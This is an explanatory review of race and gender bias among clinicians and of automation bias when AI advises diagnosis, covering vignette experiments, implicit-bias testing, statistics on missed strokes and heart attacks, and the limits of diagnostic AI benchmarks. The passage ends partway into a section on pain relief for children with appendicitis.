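# Clinician bias by race and gender, and what happens when AI advises the diagnosis

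## Clinician bias, automation bias and the steps of an AI-assisted diagnosis

Clinician bias occurs when a patient's race or gender changes a clinician's decision about a test, diagnosis or treatment in a way that medical need does not justify. Automation bias is relying too much on automated advice, either by following it when it is wrong or by missing what it fails to flag. Both can now affect the same diagnosis, because hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read scans, score risks and suggest diagnoses. Some of these systems err more often for some groups of patients than for others. The clinician's errors and the system's errors can add up, cancel out or reinforce each other, depending partly on where in the diagnosis each arises.

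### Disparity and clinician bias

A disparity is a difference in care or outcome between groups of patients, whatever its cause. For example, peripheral artery disease narrows the arteries of the legs. When too little blood gets through, surgeons either restore the flow (revascularization) or amputate. In the United States, Black patients with the disease have amputations more often than white patients do. They may have more advanced disease by the time they reach a surgeon. They may have poorer insurance or live near hospitals that cannot do revascularization. Or surgeons may choose differently for Black and white patients with similar disease. Only this last explanation would be clinician bias, and amputation rates alone are not enough to distinguish the three explanations.

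*Explaining Racial Disparities in Amputation Rates* (2017) discusses work by Durazzo and colleagues, who found that the racial gap was wider in the hospitals best equipped to restore blood flow. If poor access to such hospitals fully explained the gap, it should be smaller within them. The paper takes the pattern as a sign of physicians' judgement, since surgeons can choose between amputation and revascularization only where both are available. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because some legs can't be saved even in the best hospitals. If more Black patients arrive in that condition, the gap will widen there without any bias.

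Researchers often adjust for the causes of disparities they can measure, but *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals* (2023) notes that disparities remain after accounting for income and insurance. The remaining disparities reflect everything the adjustment left out, including unrecorded severity as well as judgement. Researchers can avoid this problem with a vignette, a written or filmed patient case in which they change one detail, such as the patient's race, and keep the rest the same, so that disease and access cannot differ.

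### Implicit bias and the Implicit Association Test

Few clinicians will say on a questionnaire that they favor one race. *Implicit Bias in Health Professionals* (Chacon-Acevedo, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit bias, which people can recognize and report, from implicit bias, an automatic association with a group that can persist in someone who sincerely holds egalitarian views. Because people can distort their answers to a questionnaire, researchers began measuring how quickly people respond.

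Researchers usually measure implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues described in 1998. *Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias* (2025) describes the race version. Faces and words appear on a screen, and the participant sorts them as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, White faces share a key with good words ("pleasure") and Black faces share the other key with bad words ("awful"). In another round, the pairings swap. Someone who sorts faster with the first pairing automatically associates White with good more strongly. The test produces a D-score between −2 and +2, which is the difference between the person's average response times in the two rounds divided by the spread of their response times. A participant who averages 700 milliseconds with the first pairing and 800 with the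 second, with a spread of 250, scores 0.4.

An implicit bias test measures different things depending on the words it uses. In *Examining the relationships among physician implicit bias, language, and Hispanic patient satisfaction* (2025), resident physicians took two versions. One paired Hispanic and White faces with pleasant and unpleasant words to measure liking. The other used words such as "cooperative" and "reluctant" to measure a stereotype about who follows medical advice. A physician could score high on either version and low on the other.

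The IAT is a weak measure of any one person. The same person can get rather different scores on different days, and practice can change response times. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* (2022) concludes that the test should not be used to label anyone racist or sexist. Chacon-Acevedo and colleagues reviewed 93 studies, 40 of which used the IAT or a variant. Fewer than half of the 93 reported how reliable or valid their instruments were. Average scores across many clinicians are more stable than individual scores, but researchers still dispute whether scores predict decisions about patients.

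### Dislike and beliefs about averages

A clinician can treat two groups differently without disliking either. Economists call it taste-based discrimination when someone acts on dislike of a group, and statistical discrimination when someone uses beliefs about a group to fill in what they do not know about a person.

An invented example shows how the statistical kind of bias works. A clinician orders a heart scan whenever the chance of heart disease is above 20%, and believes that 10% of men and 5% of women with a certain kind of chest pain have it. A man and a woman with this pain have the same finding on an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), and the finding is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the finding multiplies the odds of disease by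 four. The clinician's estimate rises from 10% to 31% for the man and from 5% to 17% for the woman, so only the man gets the scan.

If the 5% estimate for women is right, the clinician has applied one standard of medical need to both patients. Women may still have the higher miss rate, which is the share of patients with a disease who go undiagnosed. If the true figure for women is also 10%, the same reasoning is clinician bias, even though it involves no dislike of women. But the clinician's 5% probably comes from past diagnoses, which count every woman whose disease went unnoticed as healthy.

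A gap (a difference in miss rate between two groups, in percentage points) can remain even when a clinician's beliefs about both groups are correct and equal. Suppose the clinician starts from a 10% chance of disease for every patient but learns less from talking to one of them, so the findings from that conversation are only twice as common in sick people as in well people. That patient's estimated chance rises to 18%, just too low to prompt a scan. *Explaining Racial Disparities in Amputation Rates* cites research in which physicians were 23% more verbally dominant and 33% less patient-centered with Black patients than with white patients. *Educating primary care clinicians about health disparities* (2007) lists greater clinical uncertainty as a separate cause of disparities, alongside prejudice and stereotypes.

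The distinction matters when reading experiments. *Americans do not select their doctors based on race* (2024), a survey experiment with 1,498 people, concerns how patients choose doctors. Participants saw details such as where each doctor had studied, so they had less need to guess from race. The paper therefore treats its null result as evidence mainly about dislike. Similarly, a detailed clinical vignette could hide a bias that appears when a clinician knows little about the patient.

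### Automation bias and anchoring

According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, human-factors researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and others later documented it in clinical decision support. It takes two forms. A radiologist may change a correct reading because the system suggests a wrong one, or may miss a tumor they would have caught unaided because the system did not mark it. Experiments in mammography have produced both. The second is harder to notice in practice because there is no bad advice on record.

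Anchoring is a different error, in which a clinician sticks to a first impression when later evidence should have changed it. The first impression is often the clinician's own, so a physician who quickly settles on indigestion may dismiss an AI's correct warning about the heart. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 reasoned no better on difficult cases than physicians without it, although GPT-4 alone scored well above them. Goh and colleagues suggested anchoring as one explanation but did not test it. AI advice can also become the anchor if it arrives before the clinician has formed a view.

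### One patient with chest pain

Chacon-Acevedo and colleagues note that reviews link clinicians' gender bias to underdiagnosed heart disease in women, and racial bias to fewer referrals of minority patients for cardiac procedures. A hypothetical case shows where such differences could arise. A 54-year-old Black woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain.

1. She describes her complaint: pressure behind the breastbone, nausea, two days of tiredness. A nurse types a summary. Her race or gender can affect what the nurse asks, how long the nurse listens, and whether the screen ends up with "chest pressure" or "anxious, some chest discomfort".
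2. The nurse sets her urgency at triage, which decides how long she waits. A nurse who pictures a heart attack as something that happens to older men may place her lower.
3. A physician chooses the tests. An ECG is quick. A blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, takes longer, and a physician who thinks her risk is low may skip it. Beliefs about group averages act most directly here, and a test that nobody orders leaves a blank in her file.
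4. An AI system reads her age, sex, the nurse's summary and whatever results exist, and returns a low risk of heart attack. The estimate may be too low because the system learned from data that represented Black women badly. It may also be too low because the summary and the missing troponin already understated her illness, in which case a system with no flaw of its own passes the earlier error on.
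5. The physician decides. If the physician already doubted that her heart was the problem, the low score settles it. Clinician and system have then erred on the same patient, and where they tend to do so, their errors are correlated. The physician may also use the score unevenly, overruling it for a man who fits the picture of a heart attack and accepting it for her.
6. The physician sends her home and records "non-cardiac chest pain". If she has a heart attack ten days later and another hospital treats it, the first record may never change.
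7. Some years on, a developer trains a new system on these records. The recorded diagnosis is the label, the answer that the system learns to predict, and hers is wrong. If such mistakes are more common for women or for Black patients, the data have label bias, and the new system learns to rate the next patient like her as low risk.

The three main sources of advice in step 4 are image classifiers, risk scores and large language models (LLMs). An image classifier assigns a scan to a category or marks a suspicious spot on it. Sánchez reports that in the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. A risk score turns entries in the patient's record into a probability or an alert. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool of this kind, before an outside check of 38,455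 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Its users had not noticed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language.

A radiologist can recheck a spot that AI has marked in seconds, but checking a diagnosis that an LLM has argued for takes much the same reasoning as making it. Sánchez therefore suspects that clinicians find it harder to tell when to accept an LLM's diagnosis. No trial in the review tested this hypothesis.

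### How capable diagnostic AI was in late 2026

Microsoft's MAI-DxO system directs an LLM to play a panel of physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one member ranks the possible diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth watches costs and a fifth checks consistency. The paper tests the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts each case with two or three sentences about the patient and must request every further fact or test result from a second model that holds the full case file.

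Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the newest results on October 22, the day *Science* published the study. MAI-DxO named the right disease in 83% of the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, without the specialists they could consult in a hospital. Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the next test, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will be on triage in emergency waiting rooms.

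On these simulated cases, the system is far better than a generalist working alone. But the simulation leaves out much of what could go wrong for the woman with chest pain. The model holding the case file answers every proper question accurately. No nurse has shortened the complaint, and no test is missing unless the system did not order it. The difficult cases also include no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms.

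A figure like 83% also doesn't show accuracy by group. Suppose 85% of the patients in a test belong to one group, and the system is right about 86% of them and 66% of the rest. Overall accuracy is still 83%, despite a 20-point gap between the groups. Nori and colleagues report results separately for older and newer cases, to check that the models had not memorized the answers, but not by patients' race or sex. Splitting the existing scores by group would be of limited help because the numbers are small. If 40 of the 304 patients belonged to some group and the system got 83% of them right, its true accuracy for that group could be anywhere from about 71% to 95%. A more direct check is a counterfactual test, which runs the same case through the system several times, changing only the stated race or gender.

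## Experiments in which only the patient's race or gender changes

Researchers can easily run a counterfactual test on an AI system by giving it the same case repeatedly and changing only the patient's race or gender. A clinician who reads about a Black woman with chest pain and then a white man with identical pain will probably notice what changed. Researchers therefore tend to show each clinician one randomly chosen version of a vignette and compare decisions between the groups.

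With enough clinicians, individual differences such as how cautious each one is average out between those who see the Black patient and those who see the white patient. The patient's illness, insurance and wishes are the same in every version, so if the decisions still differ by more than chance would produce, the patient's race or gender changed the clinicians' decisions.

The gap does not show whether a clinician's bias was automatic or deliberate, because clinicians who knowingly gave Black patients less care would produce the same gap. FitzGerald and Hurst (2017), in *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals*, reviewed 25 articles based on vignettes and called the approach the "assumption method". Researchers who use it assume that most clinicians want to ignore race, and infer from a gap that some automatic process prevented them from doing so.

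### Chest pain and cardiac catheterization

In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) used computers in the exhibit halls of two medical conferences to show 720 primary care physicians a filmed interview with a patient who had chest pain. The physicians decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to look for narrowed arteries.

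Eight actors played the patients, one for each combination of race (Black or white), sex and age (55 or 70). They wore identical gowns, made the same hand movements and spoke from the same scripts. The researchers also varied the type of chest pain, the risk factors and the result of an exercise stress test, which made 144 cases. Five physicians saw each case, and no physician saw more than one. The physicians knew the study was about clinical decisions but not that it was about race and sex.

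The physicians referred 90.6% of the white patients and 84.7% of the Black patients. They also referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women.

Beliefs about who gets heart disease do not explain these gaps in referral. Each physician estimated the patient's chance of coronary disease before and after seeing the stress test results. The first estimates were lower for women than for men (64% against 69%), but were not lower for Black patients. After the stress test, which was abnormal in every case, the average estimates for all these groups were between 86% and 88%.

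Changing only a patient's race can also change what physicians assume about the patient. The physicians rated Black patients' socioeconomic status 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale than that of white patients of the same age, even though both were shown with the same job and insurance. Adjusting for the physicians' impressions of the patients did not change the main results. A doctor who guesses from skin color that a patient is poor, and refers less often for that reason, is still showing clinician bias.

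### An odds ratio misread as a ratio of chances

Schulman and colleagues reported the gap as an odds ratio of 0.6, both for Black patients compared with white patients and for women compared with men. The press took this to mean "40% less likely". According to California Healthline's *Racism Link in Cardiac Care Overstated*, the White House held meetings about the finding and there was talk of congressional hearings. In July 1999 three Dartmouth physicians, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, published a critique in the same journal as the study. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) summarizes the critique.

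Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. White patients were referred 90.6% of the time, so their odds of referral were 90.6 divided by 9.4, or 9.6. Black patients were referred 84.7% of the time, so their odds were 84.7 divided by 15.3, or 5.5. Dividing 5.5 by 9.6 gives an odds ratio of 0.57, which rounds to the published 0.6. Most readers want the risk ratio, which compares the chances themselves and is 84.7 divided by 90.6, or 0.93. Black patients were therefore 7% less likely to be referred, although a reader could mistake the odds ratio of 0.6 for a 40% lower chance.

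*Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives the rule of thumb that the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when the outcome happens to fewer than about one patient in ten. Here it happened to about nine in ten, so the two ratios can't be assumed to be close.

The averages also obscured the fact that only Black women had a lower referral rate. Their rate was 78%, compared with 91% for white men, white women and Black men. Because the four groups were the same size, the average was roughly 85% for both women and Black patients, which is why the figures for race and sex matched.

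| Comparison | Referral rates | Odds | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients against white patients | 84.7% and 90.6% | 5.5 and 9.6 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Black women against white men | 78% and 91% | 3.5 and 10.1 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

Schulman's team and the journal's editors agreed that the odds ratios had been confusing. The Dartmouth physicians also objected that the study treated catheterization as the best care for every patient. The procedure is invasive, and some patients who went without it may have been better off.

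The corrected figures can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Doctors did not refer 22% of Black women, compared with 9% of everyone else, so Black women were more than twice as likely to go without a referral. How much the 13-point gap matters depends on how many of those women needed the procedure, which can't be determined from an experiment with scripted actors.

The finding for Black women rests on two actresses, one playing a 55-year-old and one a 70-year-old. Something about them other than their race and sex could have put physicians off, although on average the physicians rated them the friendliest and happiest of the patients. The evidence that race matters more for women than for men fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.06). The study still had a large effect on policy. Penn LDI's *1999 NEJM Article on Physician Racial, Gender Bias Stirs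 Controversy* reports that Congress soon afterwards funded *Unequal Treatment*, the Institute of Medicine's report on racial disparities in care.

### Implicit bias scores and beliefs about biology

Schulman and colleagues could not say what kind of bias they had found, though they thought subconscious bias was more likely than open prejudice. In *Implicit Bias among Physicians and its Prediction of Thrombolysis Decisions*, Green, Carney and colleagues (2007) looked for a link between implicit bias and treatment decisions. They gave each physician the Implicit Association Test (IAT) and a vignette about a Black or white patient who arrives at an emergency department with an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The physicians decided whether to recommend thrombolysis, a drug treatment to dissolve clots.

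The participants were residents, physicians still training in a specialty, at four academic medical centers in Atlanta and Boston. ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, puts their number at 287, while Medical Xpress's *Emergency treatment may be only skin deep* (2007) gives 220. When asked directly, the residents reported no preference for white patients and did not call Black patients less cooperative, but their IAT scores showed both biases. Residents with stronger pro-white scores were less likely to recommend thrombolysis for the Black patient and more likely to recommend it for the white one.

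This result is weaker evidence about causes than a difference in responses to two versions of a vignette. The researchers randomized the patient's race but could not randomize the residents' IAT scores, so residents with high scores may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as where they trained or how readily they use a risky drug. It is also unclear which group of residents treated its patients correctly. If the high scorers gave the drug to white patients who did not need it, part of the bias was overtreatment.

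Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, noted that racial attitudes had not predicted bias in judging or treating pain, except in Green's study. They looked at beliefs about biology instead. Their main sample was 222 white medical students and residents. Participants read two cases, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient, rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10, and recommended a medication. They then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of them false.

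Half of the trainees endorsed at least one of the 11 false statements, meaning they rated it at least "possibly true". The average trainee endorsed slightly more than one. About a third endorsed the claim that Black people have thicker skin, but only 7% endorsed the claim that Black people's nerve endings are less sensitive, the belief most directly about pain. Endorsement was also lower among trainees further into their training, with 40% of first-year students endorsing the claim about skin compared with 25% of residents.

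Across the whole sample, trainees did not rate the Black patient's pain detectably lower than the white patient's. A gap appeared only when Hoffman and colleagues split the trainees by how many false beliefs they held. Those with many (one standard deviation above the mean) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and their treatment recommendations for the Black patient were less accurate. Those with few rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, with no gap in the accuracy of their treatment recommendations. The researchers had not expected this reversal. Every trainee saw both patients, so some may have noticed the contrast and compensated by rating the Black patient's pain higher, but the researchers could not test this.

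A follow-up analysis gives some reason to doubt that the false beliefs cause the biased ratings. Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment and treatment*, analyzed the non-white trainees in the same study. These trainees held the false beliefs about as often as the white trainees did, and 42% of them accepted the claim about thicker skin. But their beliefs did not predict lower pain ratings or worse treatment for the Black patient. Although the non-white sample was only half as large, the difference between the two groups in this relationship was statistically significant.

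Trawalter and colleagues suggest that non-white trainees either leave these beliefs out of their medical judgments or correct for them. The beliefs may also have little effect by themselves, and among white trainees may accompany something else that causes the harm. Trawalter and colleagues call for an experiment that corrects the beliefs and then measures the treatment, which could distinguish between these explanations.

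### Clinicians who saw their colleagues' estimates

Two decades after Schulman's experiment, Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues (2021), in *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, filmed a new pair of chest-pain patients, a white man and a Black woman who both looked about 65. The 840 clinicians who took part each watched one of them on a phone app. They estimated the patient's chance of a major cardiac event within 30 days (the best answer was 16%) and chose one of four options:

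- a daily low-dose aspirin and a return visit in a week, which was unsafe
- a daily low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two to three days
- a full-dose aspirin and immediate evaluation in an emergency department
- a full-dose aspirin and urgent catheterization, which was too aggressive without a blood test.

Guidelines recommend the emergency department. The researchers set the correct answer in advance, so the Dartmouth objection that more care is not always better does not apply.

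At first, 22% of clinicians chose the emergency department for the white man and 14% chose it for the Black woman, while 23% chose the unsafe option for him and 30% chose it for her. Clinicians made poor choices for both patients, but more often for the Black woman. Their risk estimates were about equally accurate for the two patients, so, as in Schulman's experiment, these estimates did not explain the gap.

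The clinicians then watched the film twice more and could revise their answers each time. Some did this alone. Others were in anonymous networks of 40, where each clinician saw the average of four contacts' risk estimates before answering again, but not the treatments those contacts had chosen.

Among clinicians who reflected alone, the share choosing the emergency department for the Black woman rose by only three percentage points, and the gap between the patients remained. Among clinicians in the networks, that share rose from 14% to 27%, while the share for the white man did not change significantly. Across both patients, the share choosing the unsafe option fell by about 12 points in the networks and by less than 2 points among clinicians working alone.

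Centola and colleagues attribute the improvement to how people revise their estimates. Clinicians whose estimates were far off changed them a lot after seeing their contacts' average, while accurate clinicians mostly kept theirs, so the accurate clinicians moved the others toward 16%. Better estimates then led to better treatment choices.

That explains why care improved, but not fully why it improved so much more for one patient. The researchers point out that the white man had less to gain because he started with a higher rate of correct treatment, but that rate was only 22%, which left plenty of room for improvement. They also describe the final recommendations as free of bias, which the statistics don't establish. The remaining gap was not significant (P = 0.22), but seven rounds of the experiment could easily have been too few to detect a moderate gap.

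The design has two other weaknesses. Each patient appeared in only one film, so the effect of race and gender cannot be separated from the effect of the particular actor. The patients also differed in both race and gender, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Even so, a number from colleagues changed what clinicians did for the Black woman. An AI risk score is also a number from an outside source, and a later experiment reused the film with GPT-4 in place of the colleagues.

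### Patient gender alone

In Schulman's experiment, white women were referred at the same rate as white men, but the rate for Black women was 13 percentage points lower than for Black men. Other researchers have varied only the patient's gender, in vignettes about pain. *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals*, a review of 81 studies from 2011 to 2021, describes one such experiment by Claréus and Renström, in which 90 Swedish physicians read a vignette about a patient with back pain. Their diagnoses showed a bias against the female patient.

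In an experiment by Bernardes and Lima, included in the same review, 126 nurses in Portugal attributed a man's and a woman's pain to different causes when the vignette gave no diagnosis. Statistical discrimination would produce this pattern, since the nurses had little other information. Schulman's physicians had seen an abnormal stress test result when they decided on the referral, and by then their estimates for men and women had nearly converged. That may be why white women were referred as often as white men, but it does not explain the gap between Black women and Black men.

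### Weak and null results

*Ethnic and racial differences in decision-making by healthcare professionals* (Abbey, Bealey and Beazley, 2026) reviewed 31 vignette experiments that varied the ethnicity or race of a patient with a mental health condition. About half found no difference. There was fairly strong evidence that ethnicity makes no difference to diagnoses of depression. In the other experiments, Abbey and colleagues found limited evidence that clinicians more often diagnosed *white* patients with schizophrenia or a personality disorder, prescribed them medication and took their symptoms more seriously. The most consistent differences were in judgments about psychological therapy.

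The evidence linking implicit bias to decisions is even weaker. In *A decade of studying implicit racial/ethnic bias in healthcare providers*, Maina, Belton and colleagues (2018) found 37 studies that had used the IAT, 31 of which reported a bias in favor of white or light-skinned people. Fourteen studies tested whether IAT scores correlated with decisions about patients in vignettes or simulations. Eight found no significant link, which puts Green's positive result in the minority. The other six found a link in treatment recommendations, pain management, empathy or expectations of the relationship with the patient.

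FitzGerald and Hurst had reached a more confident conclusion from earlier work. In their review, every study that looked for a correlation found that stronger implicit bias went with poorer care. Their search ended in March 2013, while Maina and colleagues searched until September 2016. The two reviews also used different criteria, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the effect faded as more researchers looked for it, but the later review's more mixed results are the safer guide.

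FitzGerald and Hurst repeat or suggest explanations for seven studies that found no evidence of bias. One study took place in an inner-city clinic with many Black patients, where many of the physicians had been born abroad. Another compared people with mental illness to welfare recipients, who may face prejudice of their own. These explanations are reasonable, but they came after the results were known, and it would be just as easy to explain a positive result as a fluke.

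Some experiments that found no bias were too small for the result to mean much. Schulman and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 288 physicians from each conference to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap in referrals, and the racial gap they found was 6 points. *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals* lists a null result from an experiment by Barnato and colleagues, which had only 33 physicians and could easily have missed a bias of that size. Breathett and colleagues' null result is harder to dismiss because they compared recommendations for Black and white patients among 422 health care providers.

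In *Unconscious bias in students of health professions* (2025), Meidert, Höglinger and colleagues invited 2,176 students at a Swiss university to read three short vignettes in which the patient's gender, age, job, surname, sexual orientation and type of illness varied at random. They removed incomplete and rushed answers, which left 422 students. Those students' answers showed no consistent difference by any of these characteristics.

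The students were from nursing, physiotherapy, occupational therapy, midwifery and health promotion, and none were from medicine. They answered questions such as whether they would postpone a break to help a patient and how good a relationship they expected to have with the patient. They did not diagnose or treat anyone. Most answers were near the favorable end of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear.

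An experiment can also miss a bias if it tests the wrong group. The students read about patients with surnames such as Hafner or Kumarsami. In an earlier Swiss vignette study that FitzGerald and Hurst describe, German-speaking physicians made less favorable treatment decisions for fictional Serbian patients but showed no significant bias against patients from Ghana. It is therefore risky to apply American results about Black patients to other countries, or to take a European null result as reassurance about American hospitals.

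### Guessing the purpose, volunteering and working under pressure

Clinicians who suspect that a study is about racism have a reason to treat the Black patient well, which usually makes any gap smaller. FitzGerald and Hurst found that some researchers had told participants what the study was about, or had made it obvious by giving them questionnaires before the vignette. In one experiment on opioids that found no racial bias, each participant read about three patients of different ethnicities. The physicians in Schulman's and Centola's experiments were less likely to guess the purpose because each saw only one patient.

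Relying on volunteers casts more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence. Random assignment works as well among volunteers as among anyone else, so a gap between two versions of a vignette is real for the people who took part, but other clinicians may not have the same gap. Schulman's physicians were attending a professional conference and may have been better informed than colleagues who did not attend. Centola and colleagues recruited through Reddit, Facebook and a hospital's training program, so their participants were probably younger than the average American clinician and more likely to work in academic hospitals. Only about a fifth of the Swiss students replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in fairness or unusually willing to help.

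The conditions of the experiment could distort the result in either direction. A clinician reading a vignette has no crowded waiting room and has not been awake all night. *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals* lists tiredness, distraction and time pressure among the things that can bring out implicit bias even in people trying to suppress it, but the experimental support for this is thin. Burgess and colleagues gave 99 physicians a vignette while varying the patient's race and the physicians' mental load. Prescriptions depended on race and load, but also on the physician's gender. Splitting 99 people by all three leaves about a dozen in each group, too few to establish a pattern.

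On the other hand, a vignette may exaggerate bias. It gives a few facts about a stranger, so race and gender make up more of what the clinician knows than they would after years of treating the same person. It also offers fixed choices and no chance to consult colleagues, although consulting them reduced bias in Centola's experiment. Schulman and colleagues defended their method by citing two studies in which judgments of written cases closely matched judgments of patients seen in person. But those studies compared judgments of how active rheumatoid arthritis was, which does not show that a racial gap will be the same on paper and in the clinic.

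Vignettes also leave out the conversation between clinician and patient. Every clinician receives the same complete history, whatever the patient's race or gender, whereas a real patient has to give that history to someone who may interrupt or stop asking questions. Maina and colleagues found seven studies of implicit bias in real encounters between clinicians and patients, and in all seven, clinicians with stronger bias communicated worse. Only two studies in their review measured real patients' clinical outcomes, and only one of those found a link with implicit bias.

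## Patient records: who is diagnosed late, missed or treated less

Hospital records cover far more people than vignette studies and contain much of what vignettes leave out, including real patients, the results of their conversations with clinicians, and what happened afterwards. But nobody assigned the patients' race or gender at random, so the groups may differ in how ill they are, when they seek help and which hospital they go to. When such a difference also affects the outcome, it can create a gap that looks like an effect of race or gender, a problem called confounding. Researchers adjust for the differences they can find in the records, and disputes over a study are usually about what the records leave out.

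### Strokes and heart attacks sent home

Hospitals seldom record that they missed a diagnosis, so researchers have to infer it. Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, examined 187,188 stroke admissions in nine US states. In 12.7% of them, an emergency department had sent the patient home with a different diagnosis during the previous 30 days.

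Many of those earlier visits may have had nothing to do with the stroke. The researchers therefore focused on 2,243 patients, 1.2% of the total, who had gone home with a diagnosis of harmless headache or dizziness. These visits clustered in the few days before the stroke admission, whereas visits for back or abdominal pain were spread evenly over the month. This pattern is good evidence that most of the headache and dizziness visits were missed strokes.

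Men had 25% lower odds than women of having a stroke missed in the emergency department. Compared with white patients, the odds were 18% higher for Black patients, 29% higher for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 30% higher for Hispanic patients, after adjustment for age, insurance, other illnesses and type of hospital. Misses were rare, so these odds ratios are close to risk ratios and the gaps are small in percentage points. If emergency departments missed 1% of white patients' strokes, for example, they would miss about 1.3% of Hispanic patients'. Age made a much bigger difference. Emergency departments missed 4.0% of strokes in patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.6% in those over 75.

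Newman-Toker and colleagues point out that women have more headaches and dizziness from harmless causes, and may have less typical stroke symptoms. A physician who examines men and women equally carefully could therefore still miss more strokes in women. The researchers also cite some evidence that Hispanic patients receive less thorough stroke examinations, which comes closer to clinician bias. Their method counts only patients who returned to a hospital and received the right diagnosis there. It leaves out people who died at home after a missed stroke, and if this happens more often in one group, the study understates that group's miss rate.

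The pattern for heart disease is similar, but the estimates are less precise. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* (Harris, Desai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pope and colleagues in which emergency departments mistakenly sent home about 2% of patients whose hearts weren't getting enough blood. The odds of being sent home by mistake were 2.2 times as high for nonwhite patients and 6.7 times as high for women under 55. So few patients were missed that the true figure for younger women could be anywhere from 1.4 to 32.5. The 54-year-old Black woman with chest pain in the earlier example belongs to both groups.

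### Age at diagnosis and delay

*Population-wide analysis of differences in disease progression patterns in men and women* (Westergaard, Moseley and colleagues, 2019) looked for late diagnosis across all diseases, using 21 years of hospital data on the whole population of Denmark, 6.9 million people. Men and women differed in average age at first hospital diagnosis for nearly a thousand of 1,369 diagnoses (the paper gives both 986 and 963). Women were older in most of these. The exceptions were cancers, blood and immune diseases, and diseases of the urinary and reproductive organs.

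An older age at diagnosis does not necessarily mean the diagnosis was delayed, because the disease may have started later. Hospital data rarely include when symptoms began. Women also live longer than men, which by itself raises their average age at diagnosis for any disease that people still develop in old age.

The order of diagnoses is more suggestive. Among Danish patients with both chronic ischemic heart disease (narrowed heart arteries) and attacks of rapid heartbeat, 59% of men and 45% of women received the heart disease diagnosis first. Physicians may have treated the women's symptoms as a rhythm problem before looking at their arteries, or the two diseases may develop in a different order in women. Westergaard and colleagues mention both possibilities but cannot choose between them.

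*Unsupervised characterization of 100,272 EHR patients identifies high-risk groups* (Xian, Smoller and colleagues, 2026) used records from the United States and found 204 conditions with a significant gap between women and men in the timing of first diagnosis, after adjusting for number of visits and age at first hospital visit. In 140 of them, women were diagnosed later. Before the adjustment, women had an earlier first diagnosis in almost every category of disease, which seemed to contradict the Danish results. But women had started coming to the hospital at a younger age and had made more visits, about 100 on average compared with 86 for men, which gave them more chances to receive a diagnosis.

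That reversal supports the Danish finding, although adjusting for the number of visits can distort the estimate. A woman whose doctor misses her illness may have to come back several times. The adjustment then compares her with a man who made as many visits, even though the delay caused her extra ones.

Measuring the time from first symptoms to diagnosis avoids some of these problems, and the results vary by disease. *A Bayesian analysis of diagnostic timelines* found no difference between men and women for most types of dementia, but men waited about two years longer than women to be diagnosed with one type that changes behavior. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* found longer delays for women than for men among patients in southern Italy.

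*Factors Associated with Time to Sarcoma Diagnosis* is a survey of people with sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue. It separates the time patients took to see a doctor from the time the health system then took to diagnose them. The results depend on patients' memories and on who chose to answer. Men and women both waited a median of 30 days before seeing a doctor. After that visit, the median time to diagnosis was 35 days for men and 60 for women. Women's slowness to seek help cannot explain this gap, because it appears only after the first visit, but differences in their tumors or symptoms could.

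### Pain relief

Comparing patients who have the same disease removes one source of confounding. In *Racial Disparities in Pain Management of Children With Appendicitis in Emergency Departments*, Goyal, Kuppermann and colleagues (2015) chose appendicitis because it is painful, needs surgery and has a clear diagnosis. They used national survey data on US emergency visits from 2003 to 2010 by patients aged up to 21.

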